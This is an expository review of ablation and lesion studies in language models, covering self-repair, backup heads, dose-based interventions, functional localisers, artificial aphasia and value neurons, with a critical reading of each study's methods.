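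McGrath and colleagues found that for most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. The total effect would be expected to be at least as large, because an ablation also deprives later layers of input they need. In one example, when they ablated the attention heads of layer 18, the attention heads of layer 20 contributed more, while other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

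The experimenters also found a second kind of response. Late MLPs often lower the logit of the preferred answer, which the paper calls erasure. When the experimenters removed an attention layer that promoted the answer, these MLPs lowered its logit less.

In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Ablating layer 23, out of 32, gave the most predictable response. The direct effect of the ablated layer explained 92 per cent of the variation in that response, though this figure doesn't measure how much of the loss was restored. Almost all of the response to ablating layer 23 came from MLPs erasing less, so the image of new heads growing fits it poorly.

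The paper illustrates the difference between a backup and a counterweight with a toy model in which compensation is perfect. Partial compensation can make the two easy to confuse. Consider two networks in which component X adds 2 to the margin directly. In the first, component Y is a backup that adds 1.4 only when X is missing. In the second, Y is a counterweight that always subtracts 0.7 times whatever X adds. Removing X lowers the margin by 0.6 in both networks.

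| | Y is a backup | Y is a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Margin with both | 2 | 0.6 |
| Margin without X | 1.4 | 0 |
| Margin without Y | 2 | 2 |
| Margin without either | 0 | 0 |
| Direct effect of X | 2 | 2 |
| Total effect of X | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Interaction term | +1.4 | +1.4 |

In both networks, 70 per cent of X's direct effect seems to come back after X is removed, and the interaction term is the same. Most of the behaviour survives the loss of X if Y is a backup, but none survives if Y is a counterweight, because X and Y together contributed only 0.6 to the margin. Removing Y alone distinguishes the two cases, since the margin stays the same if Y is a backup and rises if Y is a counterweight.

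Self-repair doesn't require dropout, the form of internal damage that Pope cited, because Chinchilla 7B shows self-repair and was trained without any form of dropout. Wang and colleagues had suggested dropout as the cause, and it might still strengthen self-repair in other models.

It is unclear why a model would learn backups for ablated components, since a trained model is never ablated in ordinary use and the backups seem to waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components by accident, which would make backups useful during training, but they offer no evidence for this. Erasure doesn't need such an explanation, because the opposing MLPs are already active in the intact model, perhaps to keep it from becoming overconfident.

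### Partial and noisy repair

Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda went beyond these narrow tasks in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They ablated attention heads by substituting values from general text. Later components usually restored only part of a head's direct effect, and the amount varied greatly from prompt to prompt. They concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain this self-repair, and identified two that contribute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, call it the most systematic study of self-repair before their own.

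Removing a component can understate its contribution because of LayerNorm, the step that rescales the residual stream. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 logits, 2 of which come from one head, and that the head's output accounts for a fifth of the stream's squared length and is at right angles to the rest. Removing the head shrinks the stream to √0.8 ≈ 0.89 of its original length. Dividing by this smaller length raises the other contributions from 8 logits to about 8.9, so the lead falls by about 1.1 instead of 2, although no other component has changed its output.

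The other mechanism involves small sets of neurons in late MLPs whose output opposes that of an earlier head. When the head is removed, this opposing output shrinks. McGrath and colleagues had seen the same effect in whole MLPs.

Rescaling seems to matter less in the two later studies. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the responses they checked to rescaling. When Gong and colleagues held the scaling factors at their values in the intact model, GPT-2's backup heads still grew in importance by 81 per cent as much as they had without this control.

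### Searching for backups after the main heads are gone

Someone who ablates GPT-2's heads one at a time has little chance of noticing the backups. Gong and colleagues therefore begin with the main name movers and look for heads that matter more once these are gone. Their method, conditional co-ablation, ablates each of the other 141 heads twice, once in the intact network and once with the main heads removed. If S stands for the main heads and the subscripts of z list what has been removed, the score of head u is

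score(u) = E(z_S − z_{S,u}) − E(z − z_u).

Here E turns a change v in all the logits into a single number,

E(v) = Σ_t p_t (v_t − v̄)², with v̄ = Σ_t p_t v_t,

which is the variance of the change when each token counts in proportion to its probability in the intact model. Subtracting the mean is sensible because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't alter the probabilities.

The score resembles the interaction term between u and the main heads, treated as one part, but E squares the change, so the score reflects the size of an effect and not its direction. If E squared the changes in margin in the toy example, the backup would score 1.4² − 0 = 1.96 and the counterweight 0 − 1.4² = −1.96. The method therefore selects components that take over rather than those that merely stop opposing.

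Removing single components does not require a search through combinations. A scan takes about six seconds for GPT-2 small on one graphics processor and six minutes for a Llama model with eight billion parameters.

Gong and colleagues tested the score by comparing its ranking of heads with the eight backups Wang and colleagues documented. They report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for guessing. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best estimate of each head's effect in the intact network and 0.758 for ablating heads only after removing the main ones. Much of the information therefore comes from comparing a head's effect before and after the main heads are removed.

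The result also depends on removing the right heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers chose the 16 that best matched the main name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change to the output. When they removed one of these sets instead, the score fell to 0.40 on average, slightly worse than guessing. General damage to the network therefore doesn't trigger the backups.

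Although the ranking's ROC-AUC was 0.941, an experimenter who took its top eight heads would get only four documented backups. The top 20 contained six. Some of the other highly ranked heads may be backups that earlier work missed. The researchers removed the main heads and froze the eight highest-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. This reduced the margin by another 0.90, compared with 0.57 for freezing the documented backups and 0.27 for freezing eight random heads.

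GPT-2's backup heads can also be detected in the intact network. Ranking heads by how closely their activity tracks that of the main name movers gives 0.93, and ranking them by how strongly they attend to the right name gives 0.96, though the second ranking requires knowing what a name mover does. A perfectly dormant backup can be harder to detect. Gong and colleagues prove that it can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by its activity, its single-ablation effect and the output's sensitivity to it.

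There is less evidence from other circuits because no other model has a documented list of backups. In 11 of 12 tests with four kinds of attention head, the score correlated positively with how much repair each head contributed, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the main induction heads along with ten heads picked by the method always hurt copying more than removing them along with ten random heads. Averaged over the model families, though, removing the method's picks did no more damage than removing heads chosen by a good gradient estimate from the intact network.

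### Compensation as released opposition

Ahmad and colleagues think that most supposed repair comes from components that were already counteracting the ablated one. An ordinary ablation can't test this because it compares only two states, intact and ablated. A component that switches on when another fails may look the same in both states as one that responds in proportion to its input. The researchers therefore changed components in steps.

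Researchers tested versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with seven to nine billion parameters on judging whether a statement is true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model they identified a core of one or two neurons (one in Llama) with a large influence on the verdict. Replacing the core's activity with its value on the other statement in the pair reduced the model's preference for the right verdict by 53 to 57 per cent. This effect is strikingly local, but the replacement adds evidence for the wrong verdict, so it probably does more harm than just removing the core's evidence would.

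Suppose a core neuron has activity a on the statement shown and a′ on its partner. With m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a, the experimenters set the activity to

a(λ) = m − λΔ/2,

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at 0 it no longer favours either verdict, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite statement. Any replacement value v corresponds to a dose,

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ.

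Zero ablation can reverse a neuron's evidence instead of deleting it. Suppose a neuron has activity 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, so the midpoint of 2 favors neither. Setting the activity to 0 on a true statement moves it from 1 above the midpoint to 2 below. This multiplies the neuron's evidence by λ = 2(2 − 0)/(−2) = −2, which reverses it and doubles its strength.

Mean ablation has a dose near 0 on average if the reference set is balanced. But when a neuron's two values are close together, Δ is small and the dose can be large. It reached 5.1 in these data. Resampling from a balanced set is about equally likely to draw a value from a statement with the same verdict, which gives a dose near 1 and changes little, or from one with the opposite verdict, which gives a dose near −1. Some of the noise in earlier studies may come from such uncontrolled doses.

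At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much other components supported the right verdict. They replaced a component's activity with its value on the partner statement, at the corresponding dose, and recorded how far the margin between "true" and "false" fell. This support, E_r, roughly followed a straight line,

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

The constant own_r is the support that doesn't depend on the core, and the slope γ_r measures the coupling between the component and the core. A relay is a component with a positive slope, and a counterweight is one with a negative slope.

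For one neuron in the Gemma model, the fitted values on true statements are own = −0.33 and γ = −0.73. The neuron opposes the right verdict by 1.06 when the core is at its normal value and by 0.33 at dose 0. An ordinary ablation would record this drop of 0.73 as repair, although the neuron still opposes the right verdict. It begins to support that verdict only when the dose falls to about −0.46, where the core is already providing evidence for the wrong answer.

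The response might be roughly linear because of how the weights connect the core neuron to later ones. A later neuron receives w · x, where w is its input weights and x is the residual stream. If the core neuron's activity changes by δ and its output vector is v_c, the later neuron's input changes by δ(w · v_c), ignoring the layers between them and any rescaling. Its output then changes roughly in proportion, as long as the change is small.

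The alignment between w and v_c can therefore help predict the coupling before anyone runs the model. Ahmad and colleagues compared each component's alignment with that of 2,000 random ones in the same layer. The resulting measure had a rank correlation of between 0.55 and 0.82 with the size of the slope in the four models. It doesn't predict the slope's sign, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also tracks a component's overall effect in the intact model about as well as the slope, so it may reflect general involvement in the task.

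The researchers report that 68 of 81 components follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. They chose these components because their output vectors favoured or disfavoured words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold for other components. The figure of 68 comes from a test of whether a slope differs reliably from zero, which does not establish that the response is a straight line.

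A line fitted to the responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at ½ and −½, explaining 65 to 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the error, so the responses bend slightly. Still, they change too gradually for a component that switches on only after the core has failed. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and the linear law no longer holds.

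### The two accounts on the same circuit

Both groups also studied GPT-2's name-completion circuit. Ahmad and colleagues swapped the two names in the prompt and used the resulting outputs to set doses for two of the main name movers, both in layer 9. Ten other heads in the circuit are in later layers, so they can respond. Seven of these followed the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, −0.89, belongs to head 7 of layer 10, a negative name mover, which makes the name the model is about to produce less likely. The next steepest is −0.13, and the slopes of all seven heads the paper lists as backups add up to only −0.32.

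An eighth head, another negative name mover, had a curved response. It depended on the core largely through head 7 of layer 10, and its response became nearly straight when the researchers controlled that head too. One counterweight can therefore hide how strongly another is coupled to the core.

Gong and colleagues' figures show how direct contributions to the margin shift when the three main heads are removed. The row for everything else is the difference between the heads' total and the measured margin.

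| Source | Intact network | Main heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 documented backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Everything else | +0.26 | +0.22 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

Removing the main heads removes their contribution of 2.52, but the backups' contribution rises by 1.11 and that of the other heads by 1.17. By this measure, about half of the compensation comes from known backups and half from heads that had, on balance, opposed the right name. The second group includes the negative name movers, but its total ends up positive, so some of its heads must support the right name after the removal.

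Neither account's terms quite fit the eight backups. They already contribute 0.57 in the intact network, so they are not dormant, and they do not oppose the right answer, because removing them together lowers the margin by 0.30. Ahmad and colleagues count several of them as counterweights because their slopes are negative, but a head that supports the answer a little at first and more later also has a negative slope. The term "standing opposition" fits head 7 of layer 10 much better.

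Gong and colleagues' own data favour the linear account of how the backup heads respond. They reduced the main heads' output in steps of a quarter and measured how much removing one backup hurt performance, on average, at each step. The effect rose almost evenly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, with no sign of a threshold.

The two accounts may describe a single mechanism for some heads. Across the ten later heads, the size of the slope correlates at 0.82 with how strongly the main heads' output feeds into the weights that determine where a head attends. A later head may attend less to "Mary" when the stream already contains a strong signal for that name, and more when it doesn't. Such a head would both have a fixed negative coupling to the main heads and be a backup. But the correlation rests on only ten heads and doesn't show which way each head's attention moves.

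The results conflict more sharply over head 6 of layer 10, which Gong and colleagues present as a typical dormant backup. Its contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when they remove the main heads. Ahmad and colleagues estimate its slope at −0.012, with a standard error of 0.007, so they can't distinguish it from zero. With a different choice of reference, however, all ten heads pass their test.

The difference between the interventions may explain the conflict. Gong and colleagues silenced three heads, while Ahmad and colleagues changed only the information about the names in the output of two of them. At a dose of 0, these two heads still produce the part of their output that is the same for either name. A single neuron's activity is one number, so its dose scale always includes zero, but a head's output is a vector, and the line between two vectors usually misses zero. A later head that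 responds to the absence of any name-mover output could therefore react strongly in the first study and hardly at all in the second.

Deciding between the accounts requires applying both interventions to the same three heads, in small steps and with the scaling factors held fixed. At each step the experimenter would freeze the documented backups at their outputs in the intact model, then the heads that oppose the right name, then both groups. Freezing the backups should remove most of the repair if they produce it, and freezing the opposing heads should do so if the repair comes from reduced opposition. Freezing one group may make the other respond more, so Shapley values are a fair way to attribute the repair to the two groups.

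The published freezing results cover only part of this. Freezing the documented backups reduced the margin by 0.57. Freezing another set of eight heads, which often included head 7 of layer 10, reduced it by 1.62, but that reduction can't be attributed to head 7 alone.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) comes closest to dividing up the repair. It separates the contributions of copy-suppression heads (including head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 small), all other components, and rescaling. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, the experimenters ablated ten heads that retrieve the answer from the prompt. Components other than copy-suppression heads supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair, and with 20 or more heads ablated, they supplied at least twice as much as the copy-suppression heads. The paper calls this the backup response, but it includes every MLP, so an erasure neuron that erased less after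 the ablation would count as a backup. Separating such neurons from true backups would require dividing the components by whether they opposed the answer before the ablation.

The experimenters also found repair in a Pythia model when they deliberately degraded the retrieval heads by storing their weights at very low precision, but left the heads running. One would expect components that respond by degrees to compensate for a partial disturbance.

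### What a null result can mean

If ablating a component barely changes the output, the component may be irrelevant, but self-repair or the choice of replacement value could also explain the result. These explanations require different checks.

| Possible explanation | A check that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| A backup took over | Ablate the suspected backup as well: the loss is much larger than the two single losses together |
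| A counterweight relaxed | Ablate the suspected counterweight alone: the output improves |
| Rescaling made up the loss | Repeat the ablation with the scaling factors held at their intact values |
| The replacement value was close to the original | Calculate the dose, or repeat with a value from a contrasting input |

Comparing direct and total effects is a quick way to find components whose importance an ablation may have hidden. It works poorly in early layers, which have little direct effect because they act through later ones. It can also miss a backup, whose direct and total effects may both be small until the main component is removed. If there are several backups, the search has to continue with larger groups of components.

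A null result correctly shows an experimenter who wants to suppress a behaviour that this ablation doesn't work, but it can badly mislead one who wants to know how much the component contributes. McGrath and colleagues warn that more important components are also more likely to be robust to ablation. An automated method that discards components with small total effects could therefore discard the main name movers. Compensation is usually incomplete, so such methods still detect some effect, but it understates the components' contribution.

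GPT-2's backups are hard to reconcile with the idea that training compresses a network until nothing can be spared. But self-repair is a poor measure of redundancy, because some of it can come from components that normally oppose the removed one and now oppose less. This reduces the damage without providing a second way to do the job, so the 70 per cent that Chinchilla recovers doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the function had a spare copy.

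## Removing groups of units chosen by a test

Removing components one at a time can miss a function if backup components take over, as they do for GPT-2's name movers, and a language model has too many components to remove in every combination. Researchers therefore often use a test to choose a group of units, remove them all at once, and compare the damage with that from removing a random group of the same size. The idea comes from brain imaging.

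### The functional localiser and the language network

Neuroscientists find the parts of the brain that handle language by comparing scans of people reading sentences with scans of the same people reading lists of non-words. Both tasks involve looking at letters, so an area that responds more strongly to the sentences probably does something specific to language. This comparison is called a functional localiser, and the areas it finds are called the language network. As Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) explain in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, these areas respond to both grammar and word meaning, in speech and in writing, but not to mathematics, music or computer code. Some neuroscientists dispute this account, partly because it relies heavily on brain scans.

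To apply the method to a language model, researchers give it one set of texts that calls on the function and another that doesn't. For each unit they then compute Welch's t-statistic,

t = (ā_P − ā_N) / √(s_P²/n_P + s_N²/n_N),

where ā_P and ā_N are the unit's average activity on the two sets, s_P² and s_N² are the variances, and n_P and n_N are the numbers of texts. They set the units with the highest t, usually the top 1 per cent, to zero. A "unit" here is one number in the residual stream after a particular layer, not a neuron inside an MLP. A model with 28 layers and a stream of 3,072 numbers has 86,016 units, so the top 1 per cent contains about 860. Zeroing one of them deletes whatever all the earlier layers have written there, though later layers can write to it again.

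AlKhamissi and co-authors introduced this procedure in 2024, using sentences and lists of non-words. The selected units' activity predicted recordings from human brains better than random units' activity did, and zeroing the selected units harmed the model's language more than zeroing others. The researchers concluded that language models, like human brains, have a language network.

Hanna and colleagues reject that conclusion, partly because zero ablation can disrupt a model regardless of what the units represent. Some units also have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and models perform much worse when these values are stored imprecisely. Hanna and colleagues argue that a search for differences in activity is likely to select these outlier units, and that removing them would harm almost anything the model does.

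Their point about selection is weaker when researchers rank units by t. Multiplying all of a unit's values by 20 multiplies both the top and bottom of the formula for t by 20, which leaves t unchanged, so an outlier ranks high only if its activity reliably differs between sentences and non-words. Their point about damage stands, because zeroing a high-ranking outlier would still harm unrelated abilities, so a lesion study has to test those abilities as well. Hanna and colleagues criticise a different study for this omission, in which Zhang and co-authors identified a "core linguistic region" of weights but did not check that zeroing it harmed language selectively.

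Hanna and colleagues instead used circuits to look for a language network. In five models with two to eight billion parameters, they found circuits for five tasks about the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five that need knowledge or reasoning, such as naming a capital. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The median overlap was 0.15 between two form tasks and 0.11 between a form task and a knowledge task, so the form tasks hardly share a network of their own. Yet a circuit for one form task performed other form tasks better than it performed knowledge tasks. Overlap may be the less reliable of these two measures, because repeated searches for a single copying circuit in Pythia models also returned different connections.

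### Social reasoning and arithmetic

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested the method more broadly in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They applied localisers to 11 language models and five models that also accept images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. For theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes, they compared ten stories about a person with a false belief against ten about an outdated photograph. For mathematics, they compared 100 sums using numbers between 100 and 200 against 100 using numbers up to 20. They then zeroed the top 1 per cent of units and gave the models multiple-choice questions.

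Removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than removing random ones. On all three theory-of-mind tests, removing the units chosen with arithmetic did more damage than removing those chosen with stories about beliefs. If the localisers had isolated the two abilities, the opposite should have happened.

The paper also reports that removing the units with the lowest t damaged mathematics significantly more than removing either the top units or random ones. This surprised Jamaa and colleagues, who regarded the units with the lowest t as the least involved in the task. But a unit with a t of −8 distinguishes easy sums from hard ones as reliably as a unit with a t of +8. Activity in the residual stream can also be negative, so a unit that goes from −1 on easy sums to −5 on hard ones gets a low t although it responds more strongly to the hard ones. The uninvolved units are those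 with a t near zero, and they would have made a better control.

Twenty stories are very few for choosing among tens of thousands of units. If no unit in a model responded differently to the two kinds of story, about 1 per cent of units would still have a t above 2.55 by chance, and the localiser would select exactly those. The arithmetic contrast has more examples, but it would select a unit that responds to three-digit numbers as readily as one that calculates. Jamaa and colleagues recommend using larger and more varied sets of examples and keeping the units that several contrasts select. Their result is evidence against these particular localisers, but it doesn't settle whether the models have separate units for the two abilities.

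### The size of the lesion

There is far more test material for grammar. The BLiMP benchmark contains 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of 67 points of English grammar, and one sentence in each pair is ungrammatical. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used half of the pairs for each point to choose units and the other half to measure the effect of removing them. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

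Their selection was stable. When they chose the top 1 per cent of units separately from each half of the data, 63 to 95 per cent of the chosen units were the same, depending on the point of grammar, compared with 1 per cent for random choices. When they randomly labelled half of the grammatical sentences as ungrammatical and repeated the procedure, the overlap fell to about 1 per cent, so the localiser doesn't simply pick the same conspicuous units whatever the contrast.

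They measured the damage by counting how often a model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The table shows the loss of accuracy, averaged over all models and points of grammar.

| Units removed | Loss with chosen units | Loss with random units | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.34% | 0.97% | 5.5 |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.61% | 1.68% | 4.5 |
| 5%, set to zero | 15.17% | 12.72% | 1.2 |
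| 1%, set to an average | 7.88% | 5.82% | 1.4 |

When 0.5 per cent of the units are removed, the damage depends heavily on which units they are. At 5 per cent, removing random units does nearly as much damage as removing those chosen by the test, so an experimenter who tried only that size would learn little about where grammar sits. One reason is that a model that guesses still gets half of the pairs right, so any lesion that wrecks the whole network lowers accuracy to about that level, whichever units it includes.

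Removing five times as many random units reduced accuracy by more than seven times as much. Backups could explain this, because most of them survive a small lesion but not a large one. The scoring method could also explain it, because a model's preference for the grammatical sentence can weaken considerably before it reverses, and accuracy falls only when it reverses.

The last row is a poor robustness check against the problems of zero ablation. The paper describes replacing the units' activations with a single average over all units in all layers, rather than with each unit's own average. In five of the seven models this average was almost zero, so the experiment nearly repeated the zero ablation. The much larger loss from random units presumably comes from the other two models, GPT2-XL and Gemma.

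The effect also varied widely between models. Removing 1 per cent of the units reduced performance by 20.91 per cent in Gemma and 12.72 per cent in Mistral, but only 0.76 per cent in DeepSeek. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average reduction is 3.9 per cent. The points of grammar with the most stable selection of units did not suffer the most damage, so units can evidently respond to a function very reliably even if the function does not depend on them.

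Kryvosheieva and colleagues mainly studied which points of grammar share units. For three kinds of agreement (between subject and verb, between determiner and noun, and between a pronoun such as "herself" and the word it refers to), the top units for one kind overlapped with those for another by 15 to 23 per cent, compared with 6 to 8 per cent for other points of grammar. No unit in any model was in the top 1 per cent for all 67 points, which counts against a general grammar module. The researchers conclude that agreement is a real category inside the models. However, when they replaced a noun or verb with an odd but grammatical one, the units that responded overlapped with the agreement units by 13 per cent, close to the lowest figure for agreement, so some of the shared units may respond to any sentence that goes wrong. The researchers also say that further interventions are needed to show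 how much agreement depends on the shared units.

### Lesions that resemble aphasia

Neuropsychologists learned much of what they know about language in the brain by studying aphasia, which takes several forms. In two papers from 2025 and 2026, Wang and co-authors claimed that lesions to language models reproduce these forms. Roll, Kries and colleagues tested this claim more strictly in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) by scoring models and patients on the same list of symptoms.

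The researchers zeroed 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the weights in one matrix at a time, covering the attention and MLP matrices in every layer of five models with about a billion parameters. They did not use a localiser to choose which weights to zero. Another language model then checked 112,426 outputs for symptoms such as repetition, unclear meaning and short, simplified phrases. It similarly scored 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a database of speech from people with and without aphasia.

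The damaged models showed every symptom on the list. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4 per cent of outputs after damage to an MLP and in 56.8 per cent after damage to attention. MLP damage tended to make outputs vague, formulaic or off-topic, while attention damage more often affected fluency and the form of words. Lesions in early layers caused a disproportionate share of the problems with grammar and meaning.

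Roll and colleagues agree with Wang and co-authors that some lesions resemble some forms of aphasia more than others. But they found that the models differed greatly from patients in both the number and mixture of symptoms. Comparing a lesion with five diagnoses always produces a closest match, even if none is close, so the resemblance is weak evidence. Roll and colleagues infer that the symptoms of aphasia come from how the human brain is organised, not from the structure of language itself.

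The difference may also come from the kind of damage. A stroke destroys tissue in one area, whereas random zeros in a weight matrix slightly affect everything the matrix does. The patients' brains may also have readjusted since the injury.

In a model with seven billion parameters, zeroing a matrix in a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, so the researchers had to damage several layers together. Larger models may have more redundancy, but one layer is also a smaller share of a larger model.

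### Value neurons

The closest counterpart to the reward sites that Olds and Milner found in rats is a set of units that Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, call value neurons. The name refers to a quantity from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. If a model has written part of a solution, s_t, the value of that state is

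V(s_t) = E[r | s_t],

where r is 1 if the final answer turns out to be correct and 0 otherwise. The value is therefore the probability that the model will get the problem right if it carries on.

Xu and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to estimate this probability from the residual stream at one layer. They used temporal-difference learning, which compares each estimate with the next and the last estimate with the actual result. The errors are

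δ_t = γV(s_t) − V(s_{t−1})

while the model is writing and r − V(s_T) at the end, with γ very slightly below 1. Training makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible.

The researchers then ranked each number in the stream by the total size of the probe's weights on it and discarded the lowest-ranked. They tested the reduced probe after the model had read the question but before it wrote anything. The probe predicted success about as well with 99 per cent of its inputs removed as it had with all of them. The remaining inputs are the value neurons, which are numbers in the residual stream, like the units in the localiser studies.

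At this early point, the probe's ROC-AUC averaged only 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks, where guessing gives 0.5. Question length alone gave 0.62, so the value neurons may partly reflect how difficult a question looks. The probe did better at the end of a response, mostly scoring above 0.8.

The pruning experiment shows that a few dozen numbers are enough to predict success, but the rest may also contain the same information. The curve would be just as flat if the information could be read from many other small sets. Training a new probe on the discarded 99 per cent would show whether the signal is confined to one small set or repeated across the layer.

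The lesion results are much stronger. Xu and colleagues zeroed the top 1 per cent of value neurons in one layer of a model derived from Qwen-2.5-7B. The intact model solves 75.2 per cent of the problems in MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. They compared the effect with that of zeroing random units, units chosen by a probe trained to predict the next token, and units chosen by Wanda, a standard method for deciding which weights to remove from a network.

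| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random units | Next-token units | Units chosen by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

The next-token control is useful because it shows that the damage depends on which probe is used to choose the units. It also shows again that a probe can select units the model can work without.

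Xu and colleagues tested factual recall after removing the value neurons in layer 2, to see whether the damage was specific to mathematics. Recall accuracy rose from 42.6 to 46.2 per cent on one set of questions and fell from 27.2 to 24.2 per cent on another, while accuracy on school mathematics fell from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent. This looks like a clean dissociation, though only for layer 2, where the lesion did least harm to MATH500. They did not test recall after the lesion in layer 5, which left the model hardly able to solve anything and may have disabled it altogether.

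The length of the answers could also explain the drop from 75.2 to 37.0 per cent, because small faults add up over a long solution. In a solution of 50 steps, a failure rate of 1.4 per cent per step would be enough to cause this drop, but it would hardly show in a one-step question. Testing the damaged model on short sums, as Shrestha and colleagues did with theirs, or on a long text that needs no reasoning, would help distinguish slight general damage from a specific loss of reasoning.

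Xu and colleagues name two further problems. One is that the value neurons may overlap with outliers, numbers in the stream that are always very large, so that zeroing them does harm whatever they represent. As a control, the researchers removed several known kinds of outlier in layer 2. The most harmful of these lesions lowered the MATH500 score by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. Outliers are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect in layer 2, but the larger effects in layers 3 to 5 remain unexplained.

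The other problem is that probes trained on different sets of the model's answers might select different neurons. Xu and colleagues made a related comparison that gives some idea of how stable the selection is. They ran the procedure on the base model and on two versions of it that developers had trained further with rewards for correct answers. The overlaps they report imply that the base model and the version used for the lesions shared about 44 per cent of their top neurons, against 1 per cent expected by chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that the interventions "confirm" a specific tie to reward, but in their discussion they describe them more cautiously, as preliminary insights and not conclusive causal evidence.

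The same paper describes "dopamine neurons", named after the brain cells that signal when a reward is better or worse than expected. To find them, the researchers had the model finish each partial solution many times, and used the share of correct endings to estimate how much each paragraph raised or lowered the chance of success. A probe trained on large changes predicted them from a small number of units. The predictions were weak, with an average rank correlation of 0.28 in one model, but still useful. When the researchers used them to choose among four candidate paragraphs at each step, three models solved 72.3 per cent of MATH500 on average, against 66.1 per cent with random choices.

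These findings do not show that the value neurons are a reward centre, because predicting success is not the same as being rewarded. Olds's rats worked to get the current, whereas Xu and colleagues did not stimulate the value neurons and name steering as a next step. In animals, the dopamine signal is thought to guide learning, but a language model's weights stay fixed while it solves a problem, so it cannot learn from the signal in that way. The base model also had many of the same value neurons before any training on rewards for correct answers, which suggests that they track the chance of success whether or not success is rewarded. A test closer to the rat experiments would be to raise the activity of these neurons whenever the model made a certain choice and see whether it came to prefer that choice.

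### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

Even when removing a group has a specific effect, the function may depend on only part of the group. Yavuz (2026) investigated this in a small preprint, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, after a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a large model, the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers made little difference. Yavuz chose groups of 12 MLP neurons in smaller models instead of testing Goodfire's neurons. Each group has only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so he could measure the effect of every one.

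In Yavuz's first study, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two possible capitals for a country. Zeroing the 12 chosen neurons lowered the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. The effects of zeroing each neuron alone added up almost exactly to the effect of zeroing the group, and zeroing the same group also lowered the margin on new questions. By the usual standards, this was enough to conclude that these neurons recall capitals.

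He then replaced the neurons' values with those from questions about other countries, and the margin hardly changed. The neurons' values were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of only 0.12 between questions, so they could hardly carry information about which capital was right. Zeroing them removed a steady signal that the model relied on, like the sudden loss of a permissive brain region.

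The second study used questions with two steps. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to identify Simba and then Scar. Yavuz recorded the values of 12 neurons while the model answered the first step alone, then copied them into its run on the full question. In three models with one to two billion parameters, this made the first step's answer, such as "Simba", more likely than the right answer for 28 of 32 questions. Copying the values of random neurons never did this.

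| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Fewest neurons that sufficed, by question | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Changed answers for which two separate subsets each sufficed | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

So the group of 12 was usually larger than necessary, and two subsets with no neurons in common could often each change the answer. Yavuz identified these subsets from the margin and did not check them by letting the model write out its answer.

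Two separate subsets can each suffice simply because neurons' effects add up, without one being a backup for the other. If each neuron shifts the margin by a fixed amount, two separate subsets can each reverse it once the whole group has about twice the effect needed. The typical group had 1.5 times the needed effect in Qwen, 1.9 times in Llama and 1.8 times in Gemma, and separate subsets were rarest in Qwen. The effects added up fairly well, though a subset's effect tended to be somewhat smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual effects.

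The same arithmetic explains why Yavuz found separate subsets for 13 of the 15 questions on which the intact model had a small margin, but for only 4 of the 13 on which it had a large margin. He chose the cutoff between small and large after seeing some of the data, so the exact counts mean little.

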